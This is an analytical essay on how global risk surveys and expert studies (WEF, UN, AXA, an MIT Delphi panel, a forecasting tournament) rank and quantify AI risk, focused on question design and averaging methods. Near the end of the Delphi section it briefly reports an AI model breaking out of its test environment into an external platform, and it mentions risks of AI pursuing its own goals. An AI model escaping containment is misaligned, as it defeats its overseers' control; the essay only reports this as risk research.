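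Changes to the list can move a risk much further than that. Crime and illicit economic activity dropped 14 places in the latest ten-year ranking, the largest fall of any risk. The Forum had moved cybercrime into that entry a year earlier, then moved it back to "cyber insecurity" in the latest list, which probably contributed to the fall. The wording of the AI entry has been more stable, which makes its recent ranks easier to compare, but the entries around it keep changing.

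AI rises 25 places between the two-year and ten-year rankings, the largest change of any risk. Biodiversity loss rises 24 places, from 26th to second, but its average score increases the most. Nearly every risk scores higher over ten years than over two, and a risk moves up the ranking only if its score rises by more than those of the risks above it.

AI's low two-year rank also depends on the question. Between March and June 2025, the World Economic Forum asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to choose the five risks most likely to threaten their own country over the next two years. AI came first in three countries, including Germany, and made the top five in 20. The question was about national risks, and a risk could rank high if it greatly worried a large minority of respondents. Even so, these results differ sharply from the Forum's global list for roughly the same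 period, which ranked AI 30th of 33.

### What a 6 could mean

The phrase "likely impact" causes the most trouble. A respondent might think there is a 2% chance that AI helps somebody start a pandemic that kills 100 million people in the next ten years. If that doesn't happen, she expects AI to contribute to about 10,000 deaths. She could reasonably interpret the question in three ways.

| What she takes "likely impact" to mean | The harm she then rates |
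|---|---|
| Harm if the catastrophe happens | 100 million deaths |
| Harm weighted by its probability | About 2 million deaths |
| Harm in the likeliest outcome | 10,000 deaths |

The middle figure is her expected loss, 2% of 100 million plus 98% of 10,000. She might score the three amounts 7, 5 and 2, even though only her reading of the question differs. On the last reading, the catastrophe doesn't affect her score at all, and it still wouldn't if she thought it had a 40% chance.

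People who disagree completely can also give the same score, which is just as serious a problem. Suppose one respondent is nearly certain that AI will raise unemployment in most countries but doesn't expect anything worse. Another expects AI to be mostly harmless, apart from a 1% chance that it ends civilisation. If both answer 6, the average is 6. A labour minister would care mostly about the first person's reasons and a biosecurity official about the second's, but neither could find them in the result. If new research led the second respondent to raise her 1% to 10%, the average would still be 6, as long as she was rating only how severe the harm would be if it happened.

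AI's scores over ten years varied widely. About half of respondents gave it a 6 or 7, including 28% who gave it a 7, while roughly one in six gave it a 3 or less. Some of this spread presumably reflects disagreement about AI, but some respondents may have interpreted the question differently, and the Forum's data don't separate the two.

Some evidence suggests that many respondents took likelihood into account. AI averaged 3.50 over two years and 5.28 over ten. If everyone had rated only how bad an AI disaster would be, whenever it came, the two averages should have been fairly similar. They could also differ because AI will be more powerful and more widely used in 2035, so the same kind of failure would do more damage. Both effects probably contributed, in unknown proportions.

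The Forum offers two explanations for AI's low two-year rank: respondents see its harms as further off, or they count those harms under other risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. The first seems more convincing, because those risks are also on the ten-year list, and respondents who counted AI's harms under them over two years should have done the same over ten.

One question about global catastrophes asked respondents to describe the outlook for technological risks with one of five labels, from "calm" (a negligible risk of global catastrophes) to "stormy" (global catastrophes looming). Of the 914 people who answered, 18% chose "calm" or "stable" for the next ten years, and the rest saw at least a "moderate risk of global catastrophes" from technology. This is closer to a judgement of catastrophic risk than the severity score is, but it covers every technology from AI to quantum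 computing, and one respondent could use "moderate" to mean 1% while another means 30%.

### How little it takes to change rank

Ranks also don't show how close the averages are. Suppose 100 people rate five risks. AI averages 5.28, and the other four average 5.24, 5.20, 5.16 and 5.12. If 17 of the 100 then lower their score for AI from 6 to 5, its average falls to 5.11 and it drops from first place to last. If the other four had all averaged below 5, AI would still have ranked first after the same change.

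The real scores are about as close as these invented ones. In the ten-year ranking, societal polarisation came ninth with an average of 5.12, only 0.16 points below AI in fifth. The two-year scores are closer still. Disruptions to critical infrastructure ranked 22nd with 3.69, while AI ranked 30th with 3.50. If one respondent in five had given AI one more point in the two-year ranking, it would have moved up about eight places there, and its rise to fifth over ten years would have been smaller.

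Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. If the respondents were a random sample of the world's leaders, the margin of error on AI's ten-year average would be about 0.1 in either direction. They aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger and harder to quantify. Even so, the risk in 19th place averaged 4.57, 0.71 points below AI, and noise could not plausibly close that gap. It is safe to say that these respondents see AI as one of the more severe risks of the next decade, but the data aren't precise enough to establish that it ranks fifth.

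### What it measures well

The World Economic Forum says the survey gathers "perceptions of the global risks landscape". IT-Online quotes Zahidi making a stronger claim, that the report is "an early warning system". A measure of perceptions only has to capture what people think, but a warning system needs a record of true and false alarms, which severity scores can't provide.

The World Economic Forum survey is a reasonably good guide to what influential people worry about. Its respondents include many people who set budgets, run companies or advise governments, and their worries affect what gets done whether or not they are right. A diplomat seeking support for an AI treaty can learn from the survey that concern about AI extends well beyond the technology industry. A company can use it to guess what its board and regulators will ask about next. For these purposes, it doesn't matter much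 that so few respondents are likely to be AI specialists.

On this reading, the most useful result may be that respondents rate AI as a severe problem for the 2030s but put 29 other risks ahead of it for the next two years. Anyone who asks them for money to make AI safer now will probably be told that it can wait. Few of them seem to need persuading that AI could eventually do serious harm, so the argument to make is about timing, because safeguards against a danger in 2032 may take years to build.

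## The United Nations and AXA surveys: two other ways to rank AI

The United Nations still asks about likelihood, as the World Economic Forum did until 2021. The insurer AXA asks experts only to pick the five risks with the greatest potential impact. AI came 17th of 28 risks in the UN's first survey, in 2024, and first of 20 in AXA's 2026 survey. Concern about AI probably grew in those two years, but that explains only a small part of the difference in rank.

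### How the UN scores importance

For its first Global Risk Report, the United Nations (2024) ran an online survey from February to May 2024. It received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111, from 136 countries, mostly excluding those with too many blank answers. About 39% of the respondents were risk specialists or academics, 35% came from civil society, 10% from business, and about 8% each from governments and the UN's own staff.

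Respondents rated how likely each risk was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, from 1 ("extremely unlikely") through 4 ("neither likely nor unlikely") to 7 ("extremely likely"). They also rated how severe the impact would be if the risk occurred by then, from 1 (no impact at all) to 7 (extremely severe). The word "if" makes the severity question clearer than the Forum's current one.

The UN combines the two ratings into a score it calls importance. Its annex describes this as a "compounded variable" but gives no formula. The published scores run from 23.4 to 37.2, so they can't be simple sums, because two ratings out of 7 add up to at most 14. They are consistent with multiplication, which gives at most 49.

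Even then, the UN could multiply the ratings before or after averaging them. Suppose one person rates a risk 7 for likelihood and 1 for severity, and another rates it 1 and 7. Each person's product is 7, so the average of the products is 7. But the average likelihood and average severity are both 4, so the product of the averages is 16. The UN doesn't say which method it uses.

In general,

average of products = product of averages + covariance

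where the covariance is positive if the people who think a risk more likely also tend to think it more severe, and negative if they tend to think it milder. In the example it is −9. Real panels are unlikely to split so neatly. If both ratings had a standard deviation of 1.4 and a correlation of 0.5, the covariance would be about 1, so the two methods would differ by one point. That wouldn't affect the ranking if it were the same for every risk, but it could if opinion on AI divides differently from opinion on, say, pollution.

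### AI's place in 2024

"AI and frontier technologies" scored 31.0 and ranked 17th. Inaction on climate change came first with 37.2, and space-based events, such as solar flares and asteroid impacts, came last with 23.4. Scores in the middle of the list were close together, so one more point would have tied AI with the risk in 13th place, and one point less would have dropped it to 21st.

The UN also listed "technology-driven power concentration", which covers the influence and control that private companies can build up through technology. It scored 30.8 and ranked 19th. Someone who mainly fears that a few AI companies will become too powerful could reasonably have given a high score to either entry or both.

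If the UN did multiply the ratings, a score of 31.0 means the average likelihood was at least 31 ÷ 7, or about 4.4, because severity can't exceed 7. This holds whichever way the UN did the multiplication. Since 4.4 is above the middle of the scale, respondents on average leaned towards thinking that AI would harm a large portion of humanity by 2050. Even so, 16 other risks ranked higher.

They probably weren't thinking of extinction. The UN's definition of the AI risk gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples, and sets no minimum amount of harm. A respondent who is sure that AI will make societies somewhat less fair might answer 7 for likelihood and 4 for impact, for a product of 28. One who sees a 1% chance that AI kills a billion people might answer 1 and 7, for a product of 7. The second respondent expects ten million deaths on average but contributes a quarter as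 much to AI's score. Risk matrices can also rank a smaller expected harm above a larger one.

AI's rank also varied by region. It made the top ten in only two of the seven regions: Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and North Africa and Western Asia. Those two had only 161 of the 1,111 respondents, while Europe and North America had 514. A panel that matched the world's population would have included far more people from East Asia and probably ranked AI higher.

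### When respondents expect the harm

The UN also asked when each risk would have a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity. For AI, 42% of those who gave an answer chose 2025 to 2031, a higher share than for any other risk.

The 42% figure is not a probability, because respondents couldn't choose "never". Their options were "currently occurring", one of three periods up to 2050, and "after 2050". Someone who thought serious harm from AI had a 5% chance of happening, most likely around 2030, could have picked the same answer as someone who was certain it would happen then.

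Each person could pick only one period per risk, and 84% said that misinformation was already doing this kind of harm, so at most 16% could have chosen 2025 to 2031 for it. AI's lead in that period therefore doesn't mean that people expected harm from AI sooner than from misinformation. The 42% figure for AI also understates how many people expected harm from it by 2031, because it leaves out anyone who thought the harm had already begun.

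### The 2026 edition

The UN repeated the survey between 19 February and 24 April 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). About 1,300 people in 155 countries took part, and climate inaction again ranked first for importance. One of the United Nations' key findings was that concerns about AI and frontier technologies, including the concentration of power, "rose sharply".

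allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) adds that AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America. That region supplied 46% of the 2024 sample. If its share was similar in 2026, at least one of the two AI-related entries has probably moved well up the overall list.

The UN publishes several rankings of the same 28 risks, and they are easy to mix up. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports AI in 24th place and power concentration in 22nd, but that ranking measures how well prepared international institutions are for each risk, not how important it is, so a low place is a reason for more concern. allAfrica's headline has a similar problem, since large-scale war rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon people expect each risk, not how much it matters.

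### AXA's survey

AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026) draws on 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries. The polling company Ipsos surveyed them between 14 May and 24 June 2026. Respondents chose five risks from a list of 20 and ranked them by potential impact over the next five to ten years, according to L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années* (2026), a French account of the results. Among the three surveys, only the Forum's ten-year question is closer to a ten-year view of AI risk.

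The previous edition, AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025), explains that a risk gets five points for each first choice, four for each second, and so on down to one. Like the Forum's 2022 points system, this favours risks that a minority feels strongly about, and the points don't measure harm.

The experts ranked "AI and big data" first in 2026, up from fourth the year before and ahead of climate change, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026). Among the public it rose from seventh to second, behind climate change.

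Few of the experts on AXA's panel are likely to have much technical knowledge of AI. L'ADN reports that 89% of them work for AXA and that the rest come from its professional networks. In 2025 the AXA employees on the panel worked mainly in risk management, and AXA noted that it had included all staff who answered, not only specialists in particular risks. Their jobs do give them useful practice in thinking about unlikely losses.

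AXA asks people why they chose a risk, which the Forum's latest questionnaire apparently doesn't. Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026) reports that 34% of the experts who chose AI cited human rights, bias and the misuse of data, and 28% cited jobs. The third most common reason was that nobody can explain how some AI systems reach their decisions. All three could do a great deal of damage, but none is a sudden disaster with a million deaths, so AI's first place is weak evidence of how many insurers expect a catastrophe of that kind.

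### Did AI really jump from fourth to first?

L'ADN warns against reading too much into AXA's changes of rank, because both the panel and the list changed in 2026. AXA cut the list from 25 risks to 20 and added a new one, social fragmentation, so it must have dropped at least six old entries or merged them with others. Several entries on the 2025 list overlapped with AI, including "risks related to smart and autonomous systems" and "ethical risks regarding the use of technology".

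If the organisers removed any of those, some of their votes probably moved to AI. Suppose climate change has 150 points, AI 130 and autonomous systems 40. If the organisers remove autonomous systems and AI picks up 25 of its points, AI leads with 155, although nobody has become more worried about it.

AI's rank also depends on who is on the panel. In 2025, AI ranked second among AXA's experts in Africa, third in the Americas and in the region covering Asia-Pacific and the Middle East, and fifth in Europe, so a panel with a smaller share of Europeans would have ranked it higher. But the panel's makeup can't fully explain AI's rise, because AI also rose within Europe, to third place. The public's answers support this. Ipsos drew nationally representative samples of the public, so a change in AXA's workforce couldn't have affected those results, though the shorter list could have. Concern about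 AI probably did grow, but the ranks don't show by how much.

### What an insurer wants from the ranking

AXA says the report aims to improve understanding of emerging risks and the links between them, and to inform strategies for prevention, protection and resilience. An insurer can use the ranking to see what worries its staff and potential customers before there are enough claims to analyse. It could also write a policy to cover liability for damage caused by an algorithm. Guillaume Borie, AXA's head of finance, strategy, risk and technology, said at the launch that large companies keep raising this subject, along with cyber threats and preparing their workforce for AI.

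AXA can use the ranking to decide which risks its actuaries should study, but not to set premiums. AXA also has a commercial interest in the subject. It asks respondents whether insurers have an important role in protecting people against future risks, and 68% of the public said in 2026 that they did. An insurer's list will naturally lean towards risks that somebody might want to insure, though this doesn't make the answers wrong.

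### First, fifth and seventeenth

The three surveys differ in almost every respect that could affect AI's rank.

| | United Nations | World Economic Forum | AXA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | February–May 2024 | August–September 2025 | May–June 2026 |
| Name of the AI entry | AI and frontier technologies | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | AI and big data |
| What people rated | Likelihood and severity | Severity | Top five by potential impact |
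| Horizon | To 2050 | Ten years | Five to ten years |
| Largest group on the panel | Risk specialists and academics | Business | AXA staff |
| AI's rank | 17th of 28 | 5th of 33 | 1st of 20 |

The UN survey's low rank for AI has little to do with its date, even though the ranks, read from left to right, look like a rapid rise in concern. In 2024, when the UN's respondents ranked AI 17th, AXA's experts ranked it fourth. The Forum ranked it sixth in both its 2024 and 2025 reports, which came out before and after the UN survey.

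The longer horizon doesn't explain it either. The Forum's respondents ranked AI much higher over ten years than over two, and if that pattern continued, a question about 2050 should have raised AI's rank.

A better explanation is that the UN groups AI with other technologies. The Forum lists frontier technologies separately, and its respondents ranked them 25th over ten years. The risk in 19th place averaged 4.57, so frontier technologies can't have scored more than that. If respondents gave a combined entry the midpoint of their scores for AI and frontier technologies, it would average at most 4.93 and rank ninth at best. Some might instead score a combined entry by its worst part, and for them the grouping would make no difference. The Forum's 2023 report did use a combined entry, which finished outside the top ten.

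The likelihood question may also have lowered AI's rank. People who think a risk would be terrible but are unsure whether it will happen give it a high severity score but only a middling importance score. Pollution and inequality have an advantage here because they are already happening. The UN's ranking gives only the combined score, so readers can't tell how much of AI's low rank comes from the likelihood question.

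AI's rank seems to depend more on the question than on who answers it. Its rank among the Forum's respondents changed by 25 places when the horizon changed from two years to ten. The effect of the choice of panel is harder to judge, but AXA's survey offers a rough guide because it asks experts and the public the same question. The two groups ranked AI three places apart in 2025 and one place apart in 2026.

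Comparing each survey with its own earlier results gives the best evidence that concern has grown. AI rose in both surveys that collected answers in 2026, the UN's and AXA's. The UN's result is somewhat more convincing, because the UN again used 28 risks while AXA shortened its list. The Forum's latest answers date from September 2025, so they don't reflect any change since then.

An official with room for ten risks on an agenda would include AI if they used the Forum's ranking or AXA's, but not if they used the UN's ranking from 2024. The UN still treated AI as a priority. It compared the importance of each risk with preparedness for it, and listed AI among 11 "global vulnerabilities" because respondents thought international institutions were poorly prepared for it.

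## The 2026 Delphi study: 272 AI experts give probabilities

The World Economic Forum, the United Nations and AXA publish ratings or ranks for AI. Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts for probabilities and tied the worst outcome to stated amounts of harm, which gives an underwriter a starting point. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5%. That is less extraordinary than it sounds, because "catastrophe" didn't always mean a million deaths. Another way of averaging the same answers could also give a much lower number.

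### Three rounds

The Delphi method lets experts learn from one another without meeting. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed it early in the Cold War. In one of the first trials, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. The highest estimate was 100 times the lowest at first, but only about twice the lowest by the end. No such attack has happened, so nobody knows whether the later estimates were more accurate.

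Saeri and colleagues ran the study online in three rounds. In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and, if they wished, their reasons. In October and again in November, they saw the group's answers and anonymous comments and could change their own ratings. Anonymity meant a junior researcher could disagree with a famous professor without embarrassment. Someone who had misread a definition could also correct the mistake.

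A few experts described changing their minds in their comments. One revised their scores for the AI race after reading colleagues' comments and concluding that cutting corners on safety could lead to quite severe harm. Another kept the same answer on environmental harm. But experts on a panel can be persuaded by unsound reasons as easily as by sound ones. The survey also pre-filled people's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

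After the Delphi rounds, experts' overall severity scores clustered around the middle of the scale, but the experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of the worst level. Saeri and colleagues say the method exposes these disagreements rather than resolving them.

### One hundred points, five levels

The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts more than 1,700 published risks into categories such as fraud, loss of privacy and competition between AI developers. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, asked the experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk between 2025 and 2030. They answered by dividing 100 points among five levels.

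| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
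| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The full scale covers ten kinds of harm, including harm to privacy, civil rights and infrastructure. An expert who expected a risk to do moderate damage, with a small chance of disaster, might put 10 points on minor, 60 on substantial, 25 on severe and 5 on catastrophic. This expert would be giving a 5% probability of catastrophe. The researchers averaged these probabilities over everyone who rated the risk.

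This improves on the Forum's single severity score because it distinguishes near-certain moderate harm from a small chance of extreme harm.

Each expert divided the points twice, once assuming that organisations and governments added no further safeguards aimed at AI ("business as usual") and once assuming that they made cost-effective efforts ("pragmatic mitigations"). Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would steer the answers. They accept that experts probably imagined different policies.

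### The results

These are the five risks with the highest average severity. The last column gives the number of panel members who claimed expertise in each.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% | 80 |
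| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% | 68 |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% | 71 |

The first two risks overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people's deliberate use of AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm that results from a system's abilities, whether through misuse, accident or goals of its own. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could count under either. Partly for this reason, the researchers warn against adding up the 24 probabilities.

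Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Saeri and colleagues chose 10% as a convenient reference level and note that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. The interval for false information includes 10%, so the count of 18 risks at or above that level under business as usual is uncertain.

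A high average severity doesn't always mean a high chance of catastrophe. The researchers calculate the average by numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and weighting them by the points each expert gives them. If one expert puts all 100 points on "substantial" and another puts 50 on "negligible" and 50 on "catastrophic", both average 3, but the second gives catastrophe a 50% chance. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) confuses the two measures in its headline. AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes had about a 17% chance of catastrophe, well above the chance for false information, but were not in the top five for severity.

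The mitigations had the largest proportional effect on competitive dynamics, cutting the estimated chance of catastrophe by more than half. One expert argued that companies could easily reduce competitive pressure, for example by setting up a jointly owned insurer that polices its members. The estimate for power centralisation fell by only about two-fifths, perhaps because, as another expert wrote, pragmatic measures target safety and antitrust cases move slowly. The size of these reductions may partly reflect how people answer surveys. An expert who had just given a probability for business as usual would naturally give a lower one for a world with safeguards, and one panel member wondered how much bias lay behind round-number cuts of 5 or 10 points.

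Each scenario assumes something about what governments and companies will do, so neither is a forecast. Someone who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely should put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at about 17%. If the risk per year stayed constant, which is doubtful for AI, the 21.5% under business as usual would become 38% over ten years.

### What the intervals say about disagreement

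The intervals in the table describe the panel's average rather than the true chance of a catastrophe, but they do allow a rough estimate of how far the experts disagreed. For a large panel,

half-width of the interval ≈ 1.96 × standard deviation / √(number of raters)

The interval for dangerous capabilities extends about 4.75 points to either side of the average. If all 120 people who claimed expertise rated the risk, the standard deviation of their answers was about 27 points, which is larger than the average. Since nobody can answer below zero, a spread that wide means that some experts gave very high numbers while many gave low ones. For example, a panel where three-quarters of the experts say 6% and the other quarter say 68% would have about the same average and spread, even though nobody on it gave an answer close to 21.5%.

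The 21.5% figure is the average number of points that experts put on the catastrophic level, not the share of experts who expect a catastrophe. An expert who put 10 points there thought a catastrophe unlikely. The project's dashboard, MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, misleadingly describes its bars as the percentage "who chose Catastrophic".

### What counted as a catastrophe

Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the Japanese earthquake and tsunami in 2011, Hurricane Harvey in 2017 and Hurricane Ian in 2022 each cost more than $100 billion. Four such disasters in the 21 years from 2005 to 2025 is about one every five years. If they strike at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any five-year period is about 60%. The Japanese disaster killed about 20,000 people, and Harvey and Ian killed fewer than 200 each. COVID-19 was the only disaster of those years to kill more than a million people.

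So the two best-known parts of the threshold describe very different events. Axios reported a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", but an expert who expected large financial losses and no deaths could also have put points on the top level.

US government agencies typically value preventing one death at $10 million or more when they weigh the costs and benefits of a regulation. At $10 million each, a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold for a catastrophe. The mismatch is even larger at the top of the "severe" level, which covers up to a million deaths but only $10 billion in losses. Even at $1 million per death, the two thresholds for a catastrophe would differ by a factor of ten.

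Harms that nobody can count are even harder to compare. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in, meaning a dictatorship that nobody can remove, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. But the scale's example of catastrophic damage to infrastructure, "multiple countries without power", could describe a much milder event. Spain and Portugal both lost power for much of a day in April 2025, and the cost was far below $100 billion. An expert who took the example literally could have had a similar blackout in mind.

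Experts also disagreed about whether to add up losses over the five years. Some clearly did, because they treated $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the period, as the catastrophic level. One wrote that AI financial scams already cost more than that, and another said the same of cyberattacks that involve AI. The researchers had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion during testing because some risks, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that each year. But anyone who adds up five years of losses could still think such a risk was certain to pass the new threshold.

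Others asked whether to subtract AI's benefits from its harms. An expert on inequality pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lost a year's pay, the $100 billion loss would count as "catastrophic" even if AI made society much better off overall. Another expert, who rated the risk of AI performing unequally across groups, asked whether to measure harm against a world without AI. The scale doesn't settle this.

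These readings could have a large effect on the results. If a tenth of the raters think the threshold has already been passed and put all 100 points on the top level, the average is at least 10%, even if everyone else puts nothing there. A risk could therefore reach 10% without any expert expecting a sudden disaster. The effect is probably greatest for risks that cause steady financial losses, such as fraud, and smaller for risks from AI systems that pursue their own goals, because raters can only be certain that a risk has passed the threshold if it has already caused damage.

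The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, because the researchers raised the bottom of the top level without raising the top of the "severe" level. One expert asked which category to choose for a $50 billion loss. Someone who sees a 15% chance of a loss in the gap and a 5% chance of a larger one will report a 5% chance of catastrophe if they round down and 20% if they round up. Losses in the gap are also more common than losses above it, at least for natural disasters, so the rounding could affect the results more than experts' beliefs about the very worst cases. The researchers decided against a sixth level because it would have made the survey more demanding without making it much more precise, but they could have closed the gap without one by extending "severe" to $100 billion.

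This makes it difficult to calculate an expected loss, because some of the 21.5% covers collapsed democracies and lost privacy, and nobody asked the experts what share. An insurer would need separate estimates for deaths and financial losses.

### Who the experts were

Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, drawn from their own database and other participants' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so panelists presumably came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, where the researchers could not track a response rate.

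About 45% of panel members who named an employer worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations. Only nine people worked at a leading AI company. Of those who gave their region, 79% were from North America or Europe.

Self-nomination probably raised the estimates. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts. People who doubt that rogue AI is a serious risk seldom make a career of studying it, and the paper adds that experts may be especially worried about the risks they work on.

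Because experts rated only their own fields, the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This kept out uninformed guesses, but it also means that comparing two risks partly compares two groups of people. Environmental harm may have stayed at 12% with mitigations because its 34 raters were more pessimistic than the rest of the panel.

As a check on the specialists' ratings, all 272 experts could also name up to three risks from the full list that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by power centralisation with 24%, so both rank high whether specialists or the whole panel answer. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but only 20th for severity. The researchers suggest that people may notice some risks outside their own field more readily, or care about harms that the severity scale doesn't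 fully capture.

Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds and 58 (21%) dropped out. That is not surprising for such a long survey, which also asked how vulnerable seven groups and 14 industries were to each risk. The dropouts could have affected the results if experts who disagreed with the majority were more likely to leave.

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists over people with a record of accurate forecasts because they thought generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. This is a good reason to have specialists rank the risks but a weaker reason to trust their probabilities, because someone can know how a cyberattack works without knowing how often one will cost $100 billion. The researchers accept that their panel may be less well calibrated than forecasters would be, and forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, though for much larger catastrophes.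 They also describe their results as consistent "within an order of magnitude" with those on forecasting platforms, but by that standard a forecast of 2% would be consistent with the panel's 20%.

The panel's views may also have changed since the experts finished the survey in November 2025. About eight months later, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident Axios mentions in its article on the study.

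### Mean, median or something else

The published probabilities are means, so a few high answers can outweigh many low ones. If nine of ten experts give a catastrophe a 1% chance and the other gives it 90%, the mean is 9.9%, about ten times what most of them answered. The median, the middle answer when all ten are in order, is 1%.

A third method, the geometric mean of odds, falls between the two here. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 1% is odds of 1 to 99 and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. If *n* experts give probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, with odds *o*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ), then

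*G* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

and the combined probability is *G* / (1 + *G*). For the ten experts, *G* is about 0.02, which gives a probability of 2%.

| Invented panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine say 1%, one says 90% | 9.9% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Nine say 1%, one says 20% | 2.9% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Three-quarters say 6%, a quarter say 68% | 21.5% | 6% | 13% |

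The last row is the panel from earlier, which has roughly the same mean and spread as the real answers on dangerous capabilities. The real answers were surely distributed differently, but the row shows how far a 21.5% mean can be from what a typical expert thinks. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone can calculate the other averages.

There is a good case for using the mean if a decision-maker has no idea which expert to trust. If each of the ten is equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is 9.9%, and a government that used the median would ignore a one-in-ten chance that the worried expert understood something the others missed. The mean is also the natural choice for calculating an expected loss.

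The mean's weakness is that mistakes don't cancel out. An expert who believes 1% can answer at most one point too low, but up to 99 points too high. If the tenth expert meant to type 9 and typed 90, the error raises the mean from 1.8% to 9.9% and doesn't change the median. Misreading the threshold has the same effect, and the comments show that experts read this threshold in very different ways.

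The median resists such errors, but it can also hide real disagreement. If four of the ten experts say 60% and six say 1%, the median is 1%. Anyone who gives a minister that figure should also mention the four higher estimates.

The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive than the ordinary mean to differences between small probabilities. An expert who changes her answer from 1% to 0.1% lowers the geometric mean by about the same factor as she would raise it by changing from 1% to 9%, while the first change barely affects the ordinary mean. This sensitivity makes sense if experts can tell 1% from 0.1%, as a flood engineer with long records perhaps can, but it is doubtful that anyone can do this for AI catastrophe. The method also fails if anyone answers zero, because a single zero makes the result zero. An analyst has to replace the zeros with some small number, and the result depends on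 which number she picks. If half a panel says 10% and half says zero, replacing zero with 0.5% gives 2.3%, and replacing it with 0.01% gives 0.3%.

The way the survey asked for probabilities may have raised all three averages. Psychologists have found that people who divide points among a list of options tend to give some to each, and someone with no idea might put 20 points on each of the five severity levels. Even with mitigations, all 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 5%. This includes the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, which one expert was more than 99.999% sure would amount to nothing. (The severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems, so the ratings for that risk are particularly hard to interpret.) An expert on toxic content thought a catastrophe unlikely but still gave it a small probability. A few extra points would make little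 difference to a ranking of the risks, but they matter a lot when the average is 5%.

The choice of average may not matter for some decisions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that most risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". Co-author Neil Thompson makes the same point about nuclear power and aviation in the press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026). The US Bureau of Reclamation, whose dam-safety guidelines the study cites, sees a growing case for action once a dam's yearly chance of failure exceeds about 1 in 10,000, or 0.05% over five years. A 10% chance is 200 times that, and even a median of 1% would be 20 times that. But a dam failure can drown people living below it, whereas some of the panel's 10% covers lost wages and online scams. A regulator who wants to hold AI to the standard for dams would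 first need to know how much of the 10% involves deaths.

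## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: AI experts and proven forecasters disagree

Saeri and colleagues counted financial losses and the loss of democracy towards a catastrophe. The US-based Forecasting Research Institute counted only deaths in its 2022 tournament, defining a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The two groups' forecasts barely converged over four months of discussion.

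### Scoring forecasts for 2100

Ordinary forecasting tournaments reward the people who turn out to be right, which doesn't work if the answer won't be known until 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already named slow feedback as a central problem for this kind of forecast. Karger and Tetlock then helped run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022.

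The tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But the write-up also reports forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the two numbers are probably swapped.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only forecasters, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts along the way, and the Institute gave prizes for good written explanations of forecasts.

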